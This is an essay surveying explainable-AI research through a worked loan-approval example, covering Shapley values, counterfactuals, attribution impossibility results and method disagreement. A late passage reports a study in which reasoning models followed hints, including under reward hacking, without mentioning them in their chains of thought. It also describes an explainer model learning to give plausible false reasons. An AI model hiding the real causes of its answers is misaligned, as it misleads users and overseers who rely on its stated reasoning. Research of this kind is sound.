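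Boge suggests that the ultimate aim in medical practice is to use the most reliable methods with patients' consent, or simply to save lives. In moral and legal disputes, it is to establish who is responsible. If patients accepted the robot surgeon because of its record alone, doctors would achieve their ultimate aim without explaining anything. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) reports a similar hierarchy from Suresh and colleagues, in which tasks such as understanding a feature's influence contribute to objectives such as debugging, which in turn contribute to goals such as trust.

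Boge also claims that the ultimate aim depends on the context of deployment, not on the individual. This is harder to accept, because a bank and its applicant meet in the same context, but the bank wants few defaults and the applicant wants a loan. Boge could reply that testing a model and handling a complaint are different contexts, but if contexts are that narrow, we would learn little more from them than from a list of stakeholders.

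### Six goals and one rejected applicant

Six goals cover most of what the three lists contain. Finding faults covers both control and improvement. Justification is split into three goals, because a manager reviewing a decision, an applicant disputing it and a bank answering a regulator need different things. Guiding reliance replaces trust, since trust is only useful when the model deserves it. Acceptance, which Langer and colleagues list among the things deployers want, is left out because a bank could win it with a soothing but false explanation.

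| Goal | Who asks | Question | What the explanation must contain | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Engineers | Where does the model go wrong, or get things right for bad reasons? | What really drives the outputs, over many cases | Engineers find real faults, and the corrected model does better on new cases |
| Justifying a decision | Whoever must answer for it | Were the grounds good ones? | The features that determined the output, and why they are acceptable grounds | Independent reviewers accept sound decisions and reject unsound ones |
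| Contesting or changing a decision | The person affected | Is it a mistake, and what would change it? | The data used, and changes within the person's power | People get errors corrected, or make the change and get a different result |
| Guiding reliance | The person using the output | Should I follow it this time? | Signs that the model is likely to be right or wrong in this case | Users follow correct outputs and overrule wrong ones more often |
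| Discovering something about the world | Researchers | Why does this pattern hold? | The relationship the model has learned, in a testable form | Independent evidence confirms the relationship |
| Meeting a legal duty | Regulators, courts, compliance staff | Has the organisation disclosed what the law requires? | Whatever the law specifies | The authority finds that the organisation has complied |

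Each of the 50 rejected applicants of type 111 has a high income and high debt, lives in the district and scores −1.

The bank's engineer wants to know whether her rejection points to a fault in the model. The 150 applicants of type 110 differ from her only in their address, and they all got loans. Perhaps people with high debts really do default more often in the district, or perhaps a clerk recorded a batch of repaid loans there as defaults and the model learned from the false records. Once the engineer knows that the address matters, she knows which records to check. Such faults may not show up in accuracy figures. *Goals of Interpretability* points out that models can learn shortcuts, such as using snow in the background to tell wolves from dogs, and that a shortcut may even improve measured performance.

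The loan officer's manager wants to know whether the bank had good grounds for rejecting the applicant. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) says that justifying a decision requires an account only of the connection between inputs and outputs, not of the model's components. "High debt and an address in the district" gives the manager that connection, but doesn't yet justify the rejection. He also needs a reason to think that an address is an acceptable ground for refusing a loan, and it would be circular to answer that the model uses it.

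The applicant herself may want to contest the decision or to change it. To contest it, she needs to see what the bank has recorded about her, in case her debt or address is wrong. To change it, she needs a counterfactual explanation. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, give the usual formulation. For an input x and a model f, find the input c that solves

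minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

where d measures how far apart two inputs are. If d counts the features that differ, there are two solutions for her. Type 101, with lower debt, and type 110, with an address outside the district, are both one step away, and both score 1. The formula does not favour either. Suppose the bank decides that moving home is five times as hard as paying off debt and sets the distances at 5 and 1. The answer is then to pay off the debt. That is sensible advice for many people but poor advice for someone who is about to move anyway, so the bank should give her both options. The explanation succeeds if she follows one of them, applies again and gets the loan.

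The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model in the applicant's case. *Questioning the AI* (2020) describes interviews with people who worked on AI products, one of whom said that users of a sales inventory tool would want to focus on cases where the prediction was likely to be wrong. Knowing that debt and address produced the rejection doesn't help the officer judge whether the model is wrong, because it would have used the same features if it were mistaken. The applicant's score is more useful. No rejected applicant scores higher than −1, so her case is borderline and may deserve a second look. This assumes that the model makes more mistakes near the cut-off, which the bank can't easily check without repayment records for the people it rejected.

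An economist studying the model would have little interest in the applicant, but would want to know whether living in the district makes people with high debts more likely to default, perhaps because a large employer has closed. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues warn that a machine-learning model learns only correlations, so an explanation of it can suggest a causal hypothesis but not establish one. The economist would need other evidence, such as repayment records from before the closure or from similar districts.

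Boge describes three ways scientists might use a model to understand the world. They can work out how the model makes its predictions and adopt its method. They can also build a separate theoretical model that both matches and explains those predictions. Physicists have taken steps in this direction using well-understood benchmark data, but Boge expects it to be harder with data that nobody understands yet. Finally, scientists can learn directly from the predictions without explaining the model, though he thinks this would usually give them a much weaker understanding.

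When the law requires an explanation, it also determines what goes into it. Articles 13–15 of the GDPR, for instance, entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A bank might comply by telling an applicant how its model combines income, debt and address. It may owe regulators a different explanation, because they care more about whether the model is sound than about any one customer. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) argues that only explanations designed around human understanding can connect what stakeholders want with what the EU's AI Act requires. But a bank might still satisfy a regulator with a document that the applicant can't follow.

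### Who used explanations in practice

Around 2019, engineers were the main users of explanations in deployed systems. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 30 of them described how their organisations had already used explanations. The other 20 or so were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools but hoped the tools would help them debug models, notice when incoming data had drifted from the training data, answer customers and pass internal audits.

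Bhatt and colleagues found that this second group mostly used local explanations to check models before deployment. None of the interviewees reported deploying a global explanation. The people affected by decisions rarely saw any explanation. Some explanations took too long to compute, and others risked revealing private data. Explanations also often conflicted with what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a spurious correlation. These conflicts helped engineers look for faults but made the explanations awkward to show to customers. One insurer wanted to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the method was slow and kept picking out a few highly unusual drivers who resembled none of the people asking.

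Another organisation, which helped lenders explain their credit models, used Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide the gains from a joint effort among the players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the gain. The organisation stated the results as percentages, as in "55% of the decision was decided by your age".

The loan example shows why such a statement may suit one purpose better than another. For a score that just adds up its features, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Of the bank's 1,000 applicants, 60% have a high income, 35% have high debt and 32% live in the district. For the applicant of type 111 this gives

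income: 4 × (1 − 0.60) = +1.60  
debt: −2 × (1 − 0.35) = −1.30  
district: −2 × (1 − 0.32) = −1.36

These add up to −1.06, which is the difference between the average score of 0.06 and her score of −1. Ignoring the signs, income accounts for 37.6% of the total, the district for 31.9% and debt for 30.5%. By this measure, income is the biggest factor in her rejection, even though it counted in her favour. An engineer can use these figures to check that every feature pushes in the expected direction. The applicant can see from them that her debt and address counted against her, but not that changing either one would get her the loan.

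Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were not a random sample. Practice may also have changed since. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a day-long workshop that followed up on the gap. It was held for academics, industry experts, lawyers and policymakers because few efforts had brought these groups together to discuss explanations.

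### Two cultures of explanation

*Position* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) argues that explainable AI is in a crisis because researchers with incompatible goals treat it as a single project. It divides the field into two cultures. BLUE XAI (named from letters in "responsible models, legal issues, trust in predictions, ethical issues") serves human values. It is for people such as patients and bank customers, who need simple explanations of the decisions they receive. RED XAI ("research on data, explore models, debug models") is for developers and researchers, who can cope with complicated explanations but need them to be faithful to the model. The colours also refer to computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it.

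The subtitle of Biecek and Samek's paper, *Explain to Question not to Justify*, indicates that they want to promote the RED culture. They looked at highly cited reviews from 2023 and found that most took the BLUE perspective. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, likewise says that most research concerns whether automated decisions are justified. This is compatible with the finding that engineers were the main users of explanations, because researchers could write mainly about the needs of customers while companies used the available tools for debugging.

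Biecek and Samek blame the crisis partly on five fallacies:

- *Models are either interpretable or black boxes.* A linear model or a tree can be hard to analyse with as few as ten parameters, and people who call a model transparent may wrongly assume that it is free of bias.
- *There is a single best method of explanation.* Different methods measure different things, such as a feature's relevance or the output's sensitivity to it.
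- *There is one true explanation, which methods should approximate.* Researchers sometimes check whether a method highlights the same part of an X-ray as a radiologist would. If it doesn't, the method may be fine and the model may be looking in the wrong place.
- *Every new method needs a user study.* Lay users will never see an explanation that engineers use only during development.
- *Explanations exist to increase users' trust.* Not all users want to read explanations or are able to, and developers need them for other reasons.

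The third point is right that no single explanation is uniquely correct, but an explanation can still be wrong about the model. The applicant of type 111 would have got the loan with either lower debt or a different address, so there are at least two good explanations of her rejection. "Because your income is low" is a false one.

Other authors distinguish many more groups of stakeholders. Biecek and Samek accept that a longer list captures more uses, but they chose two cultures because the distinction is easy to remember and apply. They also admit that some applications fit neither. The loan officer, for example, has no technical training and needs a simple explanation, but he also needs a faithful account of where the model is likely to fail. The applicant needs both qualities too, because a simple but false counterfactual could lead her to pay off her debt and still not get the loan. *Connecting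 Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) asked experts and end users what they wanted from explanations in different situations. It similarly reports that people who use a model to learn about a subject need explanations that are stable, faithful and fairly complete, but also easy to understand.

### Four types of explanation

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, classifies explanations by what they allow people to change. He starts from a theory of causation on which X causes Y if manipulating X would change Y or its probability. A good explanation identifies the causes that someone would have to alter to get the result they want. Yao distinguishes four types, which for the rejected applicant would look like this:

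| Type | What it concerns | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | The mechanism behind a particular output | High debt and the address each took two points off her score |
| Expectation | How the model behaves in general | The address makes a difference only to people with a high income and high debt |
| Explication | Whether a particular person can understand the output | "With lower debt, you would have got this loan" |
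| Role | Whether the model's use fits its social setting | Why the bank lets a model decide on loans, and who can overrule it |

None of these can replace the others, but they depend on one another. The explication is worth giving only if it rests on a correct diagnosis. Yao wants researchers to assess whether an explanation is true separately from whether people understand it, because people may be satisfied by a false explanation or unable to understand a true one. He would also call LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps "diagnostics" instead of explanations, to avoid giving them too much authority. He compares them to an aeroplane's flight recorder. After a crash, investigators start with its data, but they also look at the crew, the maintenance and the regulations before they explain the accident and recommend changes.

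Yao's scheme is harder to remember than the two-colour one, but it is better suited to goals that need more than one kind of explanation. To contest a decision, the applicant needs a diagnosis and an explication of it. To help users calibrate their trust, Yao recommends explications together with expectations about how robust the model is. To establish who is accountable for an error, he combines a diagnosis with an account of the model's role.

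Yao's weakest category is role explanation, which includes human review, plans for reducing risk, and regulation. These are ways of organising the use of a model, and are explanations only in a loose sense. But people who demand an explanation sometimes want such measures. If the applicant's real complaint is that nobody at the bank may overrule the model, a better account of its weights won't help her, and the bank would have to change its procedure.

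## Faithful, simple and stable explanations

As Yao points out, a false explanation can satisfy people. More generally, the qualities people want from an explanation can conflict, even when one honest person is explaining one decision to one reader.

### Four properties

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, collected the mathematical definitions that researchers use for the properties of explanations. They found that researchers often used one word for different quantities and different words for the same quantity. Four properties matter most here:

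- Faithfulness is how truly an explanation reports what produced the model's output.
- Simplicity is how little effort the explanation takes to understand. Researchers usually measure it by size, such as the number of features or rules.
- Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly, or when engineers retrain the model on the same data.
- Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation seems to its reader, which depends on what the reader already believes.

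Faithfulness requires more than fidelity, which only measures how often outputs match. Suppose everyone in the district, and nobody else, uses the bank's eastern branch. An analyst could then summarize the loan predictor as "approve if income is high, unless debt is high and the applicant uses the eastern branch" with 100% fidelity over the bank's 1,000 applicants, even though the predictor doesn't use the branch. If an applicant of type 111 moved her account to another branch, the analyst's rule would predict a loan, but the predictor would still reject her.

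*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* draws a different distinction, between complete and sound explanations. An explanation is complete if it lets you compute the output for any input, and sound if its claims are true of the model. "Approve if income is high" is complete because it gives an answer for everyone, but unsound because the answer is wrong for 50 people. "The bank rejects everyone with a low income" is sound but incomplete, since it doesn't give the output for anyone else.

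Simplicity, stability and plausibility are logically compatible. For example, a bank could tell every applicant, "We based our decision on your ability to repay." This explanation is short, never changes and sounds sensible, but the applicant learns nothing about the model from it. Conflicts begin when the explanation must also be faithful, because the model then determines what it has to contain.

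### What a short rule leaves out

The rule "approve if income is high" has a fidelity of 95%, but all 50 of its errors are for applicants who live in the district. It matches the model for 270 of the 320 district residents (84.4%) and for all 680 other applicants. A regulator who wanted to know whether the bank treats district residents differently would learn nothing from this rule.

Subhash and colleagues use "homogeneity" to mean how evenly a property such as faithfulness holds across groups. One measure they describe is the average difference between pairs of groups. With only two groups, this is the gap between them, here 15.6 percentage points.

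Making the rule a little longer may not fix the problem, as this example shows. The table gives the rule with the highest overall fidelity for each number of features.

| Features allowed | Best rule | Fidelity, all applicants | Fidelity, district residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approve everyone | 55% | 31.3% |
| 1 | Approve if income is high | 95% | 84.4% |
| 2 | The same rule, since no second feature improves it | 95% | 84.4% |
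| 3 | Approve if income is high, unless debt is high and the address is in the district | 100% | 100% |

Adding debt alone or district alone doesn't raise fidelity, because most high-income people with high debt get loans, and so do most high-income people in the district. Only the combination leads to a rejection, so an analyst who added one feature at a time and stopped when fidelity no longer rose would stop too early.

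The predictor's output depends on all three features, so an explanation that uses fewer cannot be completely faithful. This conflict between faithfulness and simplicity is harmless for the hypothetical bank, since most people can read a rule with three features. If the output depended on a hundred features, an exact description would have to include them all and would be very hard to read.

An analyst who must keep the rule short can still choose which cases it gets wrong. The rule "Approve if income is high and debt is low" has an overall fidelity of only 85%. It matches the model's decision for every district resident, but for only 77.9% of everyone else. It would serve a regulator checking decisions in the district better than the rule with 95% fidelity, although it also leaves out the address.

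LIME, the method that fits a simple model near one input, states the compromise as a formula. In the notation of Subhash and colleagues, it looks for the explanation E that minimises

L(E) + λ Ω(E)

where L measures how far E departs from the model near the input, Ω measures how complicated E is, and λ sets the price of complexity. The same formula can compare the two rules for the whole loan predictor if L is the share of applicants a rule gets wrong and Ω is the number of features it uses. The one-feature rule costs 0.05 + λ and the three-feature rule costs 3λ. The short rule therefore wins whenever λ is above 0.025. The formula can't tell the bank what λ should be, and the answer depends on what the explanation is for.

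Local explanations often avoid the conflict. For the 400 applicants with a low income, "your income is low" is short and exact, because the predictor would reject them whatever their debt or address. For an applicant of type 111, "your debt is high and you live in the district" is also exact, because the predictor would reject her whatever her income.

### Giving each feature a score

The most common local explanations are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to one output. SHAP uses Shapley values for these attributions. For the applicant of type 111, the Shapley values of her numerical score were easy to calculate because the score adds up its features. The approve/reject decision is not a sum of the features, so calculating its Shapley values has to include combinations of features.

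Let v(S) be the share of the 1,000 applicants who would get a loan if their features in the set S were changed to this applicant's values and their other features stayed the same. With no features changed, v is 0.55, the bank's ordinary approval rate. If everyone had a high income, it would be 0.88. If everyone also had high debt, it would fall to 0.68, and if everyone also lived in the district, it would be 0. In this order, income adds 0.33, debt takes away 0.20 and the district takes away 0.68.

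Another order gives different figures. If the district comes first, then debt, then income, the approval rate goes from 0.55 to 0.40, then to 0, and stays there. The district now takes away only 0.15 and income adds nothing. The Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all possible orders. For feature i among n features, it is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

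where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For this applicant, the six possible orders average out to +0.19 for income, −0.35 for debt and −0.39 for the district. These add up to −0.55, the difference between her result of 0 and the average of 0.55.

Income was the largest factor in her score but the smallest in her decision. Both calculations are correct and use the same method on the same model and person. They differ only in which of the model's outputs they explain.

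### What the scores cannot tell her

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive attribution for income does not, in general, mean that earning more would help an applicant. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. They call a method *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline cases. They call it *linear* if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get if it were the only one. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's rates of change along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

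A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose the baseline consists of two people who earn £20,000 and £80,000, and a model rates their chances of repaying at 0.2 and 0.6. Their average is 0.4. An applicant who earns £50,000 gets 0.5, so any complete method must give her income a score of +0.1. Now compare two models that both fit these figures:

- In model A, the rating rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.6. A raise of £5,000 would lift the applicant to about 0.52.
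- In model B, the rating climbs to 0.7 at £40,000, falls to 0.3 at £60,000 and then recovers to 0.6. The same raise would drop her to 0.4.

The attribution is +0.1 in both cases, so nobody could use it to tell A from B. The same problem arises in models with many features because, by linearity, a feature that does not interact with the others gets the same score as it would in a one-feature model.

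The theorem expresses this as a limit on tests. Someone sees only the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with income here" and "it falls". Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the other is true, both taken for the model on which the test does worst. For every complete and linear method and every such test,

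specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already reaches 1, with 0.5 for each.

This rests on two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its present value, with some baseline cases outside the range the question concerns. Second, the possible models must include enough functions made of straight pieces, like A and B. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second assumption. The loan predictor's yes/no features do not meet the first, although Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values.

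Attributions can be informative despite the theorem. If the model is linear, they reveal its behaviour. The gradient, the model's rate of change at the input, is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Knowledge about the training data or learning algorithm might also rule out models like B. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, attributions could still work on most models that people build.

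Bilodeau and colleagues tested that last possibility on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a feature, and whether raising or lowering that feature would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Attribution methods can therefore fail on trained networks as well as on worst-case models, though these networks were small and the questions concerned fairly small changes.

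Their own suggestion is to test the model directly, for example by changing the income on a loan application and running the model again to see whether a raise would help. They calculate that, if a model's output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for sensitivity to small changes, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This method answers a narrow question well, but someone has to know which question to ask. For the loan predictor, only eight runs are needed to answer every possible question about its outputs.

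### Stability

A faithful explanation may have to differ greatly between two similar people. Applicants of types 110 and 111 both have high debt and differ only in their address. In the Shapley values for the decision, debt has a score of −0.07 for type 110 and −0.35 for type 111. The scores differ because high debt stops a high earner from getting a loan inside the district but not outside it. An explanation that gave debt the same score in both cases would be more stable but would misdescribe at least one of them.

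The usual measures of stability can't distinguish this kind of change from a defect. One of them, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in an explanation E when the input x moves by no more than a distance r:

max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

An explanation that is the same for everyone gets zero, the best possible score for stability, even if it is unfaithful. Subhash and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how much faithfulness may fall, then making explanations as stable as possible within that limit.

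But explanations also often change more than the model does, which faithfulness doesn't require. Gradients tend to be noisy, so two nearly identical images can get the same output but different explanations. An attacker could alter a medical scan imperceptibly so that the highlighted area moves away from a tumour while the model's diagnosis stays the same. A common remedy is smoothing, which averages the explanations of many nearby inputs. Subhash and colleagues cite work in which smoothing made explanations much less faithful, and a proof that it makes them more faithful under some assumptions. This conflict between stability and faithfulness is therefore a practical one that better methods can reduce.

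Retraining creates a different problem when two features carry nearly the same information. If the bank lets its learning algorithm use both the address and the branch, one training run might put the penalty on the address and another on the branch. The two models would agree on all 1,000 applicants, but their faithful explanations would differ.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a short proof about rankings of features by importance. They start from two equally good models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking must follow each model, so it changes between them. A stable ranking must stay the same. The only way to satisfy both demands is not to rank the pair at all, and then the ranking is no longer complete. (Completeness here means that every feature has a place, which has nothing to do with the completeness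 of SHAP.)

Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Over 20 training runs that differ only in their random starting point, SHAP might rank income first about half the time. A lender that must tell rejected applicants the main reason might then give a different reason after every retraining. Caraker and colleagues report this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. The paper is a preprint, and the computer verification of its proofs doesn't cover the survey of datasets. An even split is the extreme case, in which the two features are interchangeable, and income and debt-to-income ratio may not be.

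They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the attributions and reporting a tie where the models disagree. This suits an economist who wants to learn about borrowers rather than one bank's model. It is less suitable for the rejected applicant, because her rejection came from one particular model. If that model relied on the branch, reporting a tie between branch and address would mislead her.

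### When methods disagree

Analysts often apply several attribution methods to the same prediction and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how common this is and what people do about it in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements.

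The interviewees rarely compared the raw numbers, since 24 of the 25 considered them incomparable across methods. They cared whether the methods gave the same top features (21 people), with the same signs (19) and in the same order (18). One interviewee had seen two methods disagree about a loan denial, with one showing that a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and the other that it counted against it.

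Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. For the applicant of type 111, the Shapley values for her score rank income first and district second, while those for her decision rank district first and debt second. The two lists share one feature of two, so feature agreement is 50%. Rank agreement, which also requires a feature to hold the same position in both lists, is zero.

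They then compared six methods across four datasets and eight models, and found that the explanations often disagreed. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists online and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. The samples were small, and the interview figures measure how many people had met disagreements, not the share of explanations that disagree. But the participants were experienced users, so inexperience probably doesn't explain their difficulty.

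One reply is that the methods answer different questions, so their results needn't match. The rejected applicant's case supports it:

| Question about the applicant of type 111 | Income | Debt | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does her score change with this feature? (gradient) | +4 | −2 | −2 |
| How much of the gap between her score and the average is due to it? (Shapley values, score) | +1.60 | −1.30 | −1.36 |
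| How much of the gap between her decision and the average approval rate is due to it? (Shapley values, decision) | +0.19 | −0.35 | −0.39 |
| Would changing this feature alone get her the loan? (counterfactual) | No | Yes | Yes |

Every row is correct, but she can learn what to do only from the last one. The bank can therefore settle many disagreements by deciding what it wants to know before choosing a method.

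The reply doesn't justify every disagreement, because SHAP values for large models are usually estimated from random samples, so two runs can differ on the same question. The reply also depends on users knowing which question each method answers, and the participants in the online study mostly didn't choose on that basis.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead lets engineers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This could be useful if it leads to models that behave more simply, since all the methods recover the behaviour of a linear model. But agreement between methods is not evidence that any of them answers the user's question. In models A and B, two complete methods would agree on +0.1 and still not show whether a raise would help.

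### Plausible reasons and real ones

When a model works in a sensible way, the true explanation is also the one people expect, so an explanation can be both faithful and plausible. The two goals conflict when the model does something strange. Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI*, imagine a faulty self-driving car that stops whenever it rains. A separate model explains the car's actions to passengers and learns from their reactions. Passengers prefer to hear that the car stopped for a red light, so the explaining model may learn to give that explanation. Engineers then don't find out that rain causes the stops, which is what they most need to know.

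Language models make this risk more important because they can write fluent explanations of almost anything. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, want to use them for what they call Explanatory AI, which would tell people why a recommendation makes sense in their situation. A loan officer might send regulators a report on feature importance and give the applicant a narrative. Meske and colleagues say that such narratives must remain faithful and truthful. Their interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts can show that people want such explanations, but not that language models will keep them faithful and truthful. A narrative for the applicant of type 111 might say that her existing debts would make repayments difficult. That is sensible advice and true, but it leaves out that 150 people with the same income and debt level got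 loans because they lived elsewhere.

Language models also give reasons for their answers. Reasoning models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers can easily take these steps for a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether they are. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, or the answer itself hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it.

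On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

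Newer models have replaced both of these, so the percentages are not a guide to current systems. Passing the test also doesn't establish faithfulness, because a chain of thought that mentions the hint may leave out some other influence. Failing it may not indicate unfaithfulness on other problems, because a model can follow a hint without reasoning. On problems it can solve only by writing out intermediate steps, those steps may have more to do with the answer.

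The method also works for other decisions. If the hypothetical bank used a language model to assess loans, it could submit the same application twice, changing only the address. If the model consistently approved one version and rejected the other over repeated runs, the address would have made the difference, and a written explanation that discussed only income and debt would be unfaithful, however reasonable it sounded.

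## Conflicts between the people who give and receive explanations

An honest explainer has to weigh faithfulness against simplicity and stability, but a bank that has refused someone a loan may want to avoid a complaint or keep its model secret. The applicant wants to find a mistake or a way to get the loan. Much of the debate about these conflicts concerns counterfactual explanations, because researchers proposed them specifically for people affected by automated decisions.

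### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) try to help people affected by a model's decisions without describing the inside of the model. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 and would have offered her one if she earned £45,000. Their definition of a counterfactual explanation assumes that her other data stay the same.

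They want such statements to help people understand why they got a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a different result in future.

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for altered data x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, f is the model, y′ is the output she wants and d measures how far the altered data x′ are from x. The first term is large when the model's output for x′ is far from y′, and the second is large when x′ is far from x. The program solves the problem for a small λ, then raises λ and solves it again until the output is close enough to y′. The search resembles training, except that it adjusts the data instead of the weights.

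Suppose a lender's score depends only on income and rises steadily from −1 at £30,000 to 0 at £45,000, the threshold for approval, and d is the change in income divided by £10,000. For someone on £30,000, the best answer with λ at 1 is £33,750, which is £11,250 too low for approval. It is £43,875 with λ at 10 and about £44,890 with λ at 100, and it approaches £45,000 as λ grows.

When there are several features, d has to put pounds, years and exam marks on one scale. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value, and add up the results. (Yes/no features need a different scale, because this figure is zero whenever more than half of people give the same answer, as they do for all three features in the loan example.)

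The choice of scale matters in practice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With an unscaled distance, their method first gave absurd suggestions, including a grade average below zero. With the scaled distance, and with race limited to the two values in the data, the suggestions became sensible. One black student's predicted grade would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white. The suggestions for white students didn't mention race.

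This network used race in its predictions for everyone, including people whose counterfactuals didn't mention it. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that omits a feature is therefore not evidence that the model ignores that feature. A provider that wants to hide its use of a feature has a good deal of freedom to do so.

### Two true answers for one applicant

The applicant of type 111 would have got her loan with either lower debt or a different address, so the bank can truthfully mention one and leave out the other. Telling her to reduce her debt sounds like ordinary financial advice, but telling her that a different address would have helped could lead her to ask why it counts, and perhaps to complain of discrimination.

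The same choice is available for every other rejected applicant whose address could come up:

| Rejected applicants | Number | Smallest changes that would get them the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, but not both high debt and a district address | 330 | Higher income |
| Low income, high debt, in the district | 70 | Higher income and lower debt, or higher income and another address |
| High income, high debt, in the district | 50 | Lower debt, or another address |

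For 120 people, one of the two options mentions the address, but the bank can send each of them the one about debt. It could therefore write 450 true letters without mentioning the district, and someone who collected them all would find no sign that the bank uses addresses.

Such a letter may still serve one of the three purposes, because the applicant will get the loan if she pays off her debt and nothing else changes. But suppose she has already moved out of the district and the bank's record is out of date. The letter about debt gives her no reason to check her address, so it doesn't help her contest the decision, and she may spend years paying off a debt she didn't need to clear to get the loan.

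### The argument from opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this problem affects post-hoc explanations in general. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, where everyone wants the best explanation available, from adversarial ones, where the giver and receiver want different things. Their argument about adversarial settings runs roughly as follows:

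1. The law mostly calls for explanations in adversarial settings, such as a refused loan.
2. An explanation can build trust, or help someone contest or change a decision, only if it is correct.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for an output, so many different explanations are equally defensible.
4. The provider makes the choices that determine which of them the recipient gets.
5. So the provider can pick an explanation that suits it, and the recipient cannot show that it is wrong.
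6. An examiner who wants to check the explanation has to be able to run the model. But then she can test the model directly and doesn't need the explanation.

They conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot do what the law wants from them in these settings.

The first premise needs some qualification, because a bank and its applicants share some interests. A bank makes money by lending, so it benefits if a rejected applicant pays off her debt and applies again. Bordt and colleagues also accept that a provider that deals with the same person for a long time has a reason to be truthful, since it would lose her trust by giving wrong advice. But loan applications are often one-off dealings, and the shared interest covers only part of what an applicant wants to know. Both sides gain if she learns that paying off debt would get her a loan, but the bank gains nothing by telling her that her address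 counted against her.

The second premise is sound, but correctness isn't enough. All 450 letters are correct, and they still mislead anyone who wants to know whether the bank uses addresses.

For the third premise, Bordt and colleagues used the German Credit dataset, which describes borrowers by 20 features. With a common type of opaque model, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Some explanations are still false, though, and anyone who could run the model could discover this. If a bank had only two counterfactuals to choose from, the law could require it to send both, but few people would read a list of a hundred. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) suggests that the difficulty is general. It identifies two basic forms of counterfactual, one that is concise but does not always exist and another that always exists but can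 be very numerous.

The provider's choices in the fourth premise are the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model and, for some methods, the reference data with which the method compares a person. The loan example shows how much the last of these can matter. When the bank compared the applicant with all 1,000 applicants, the district's Shapley value for her score was −1.36. Suppose the bank compares her only with the 320 applicants from her own district, of whom 46.9% have a high income and 37.5% have high debt. The values are then

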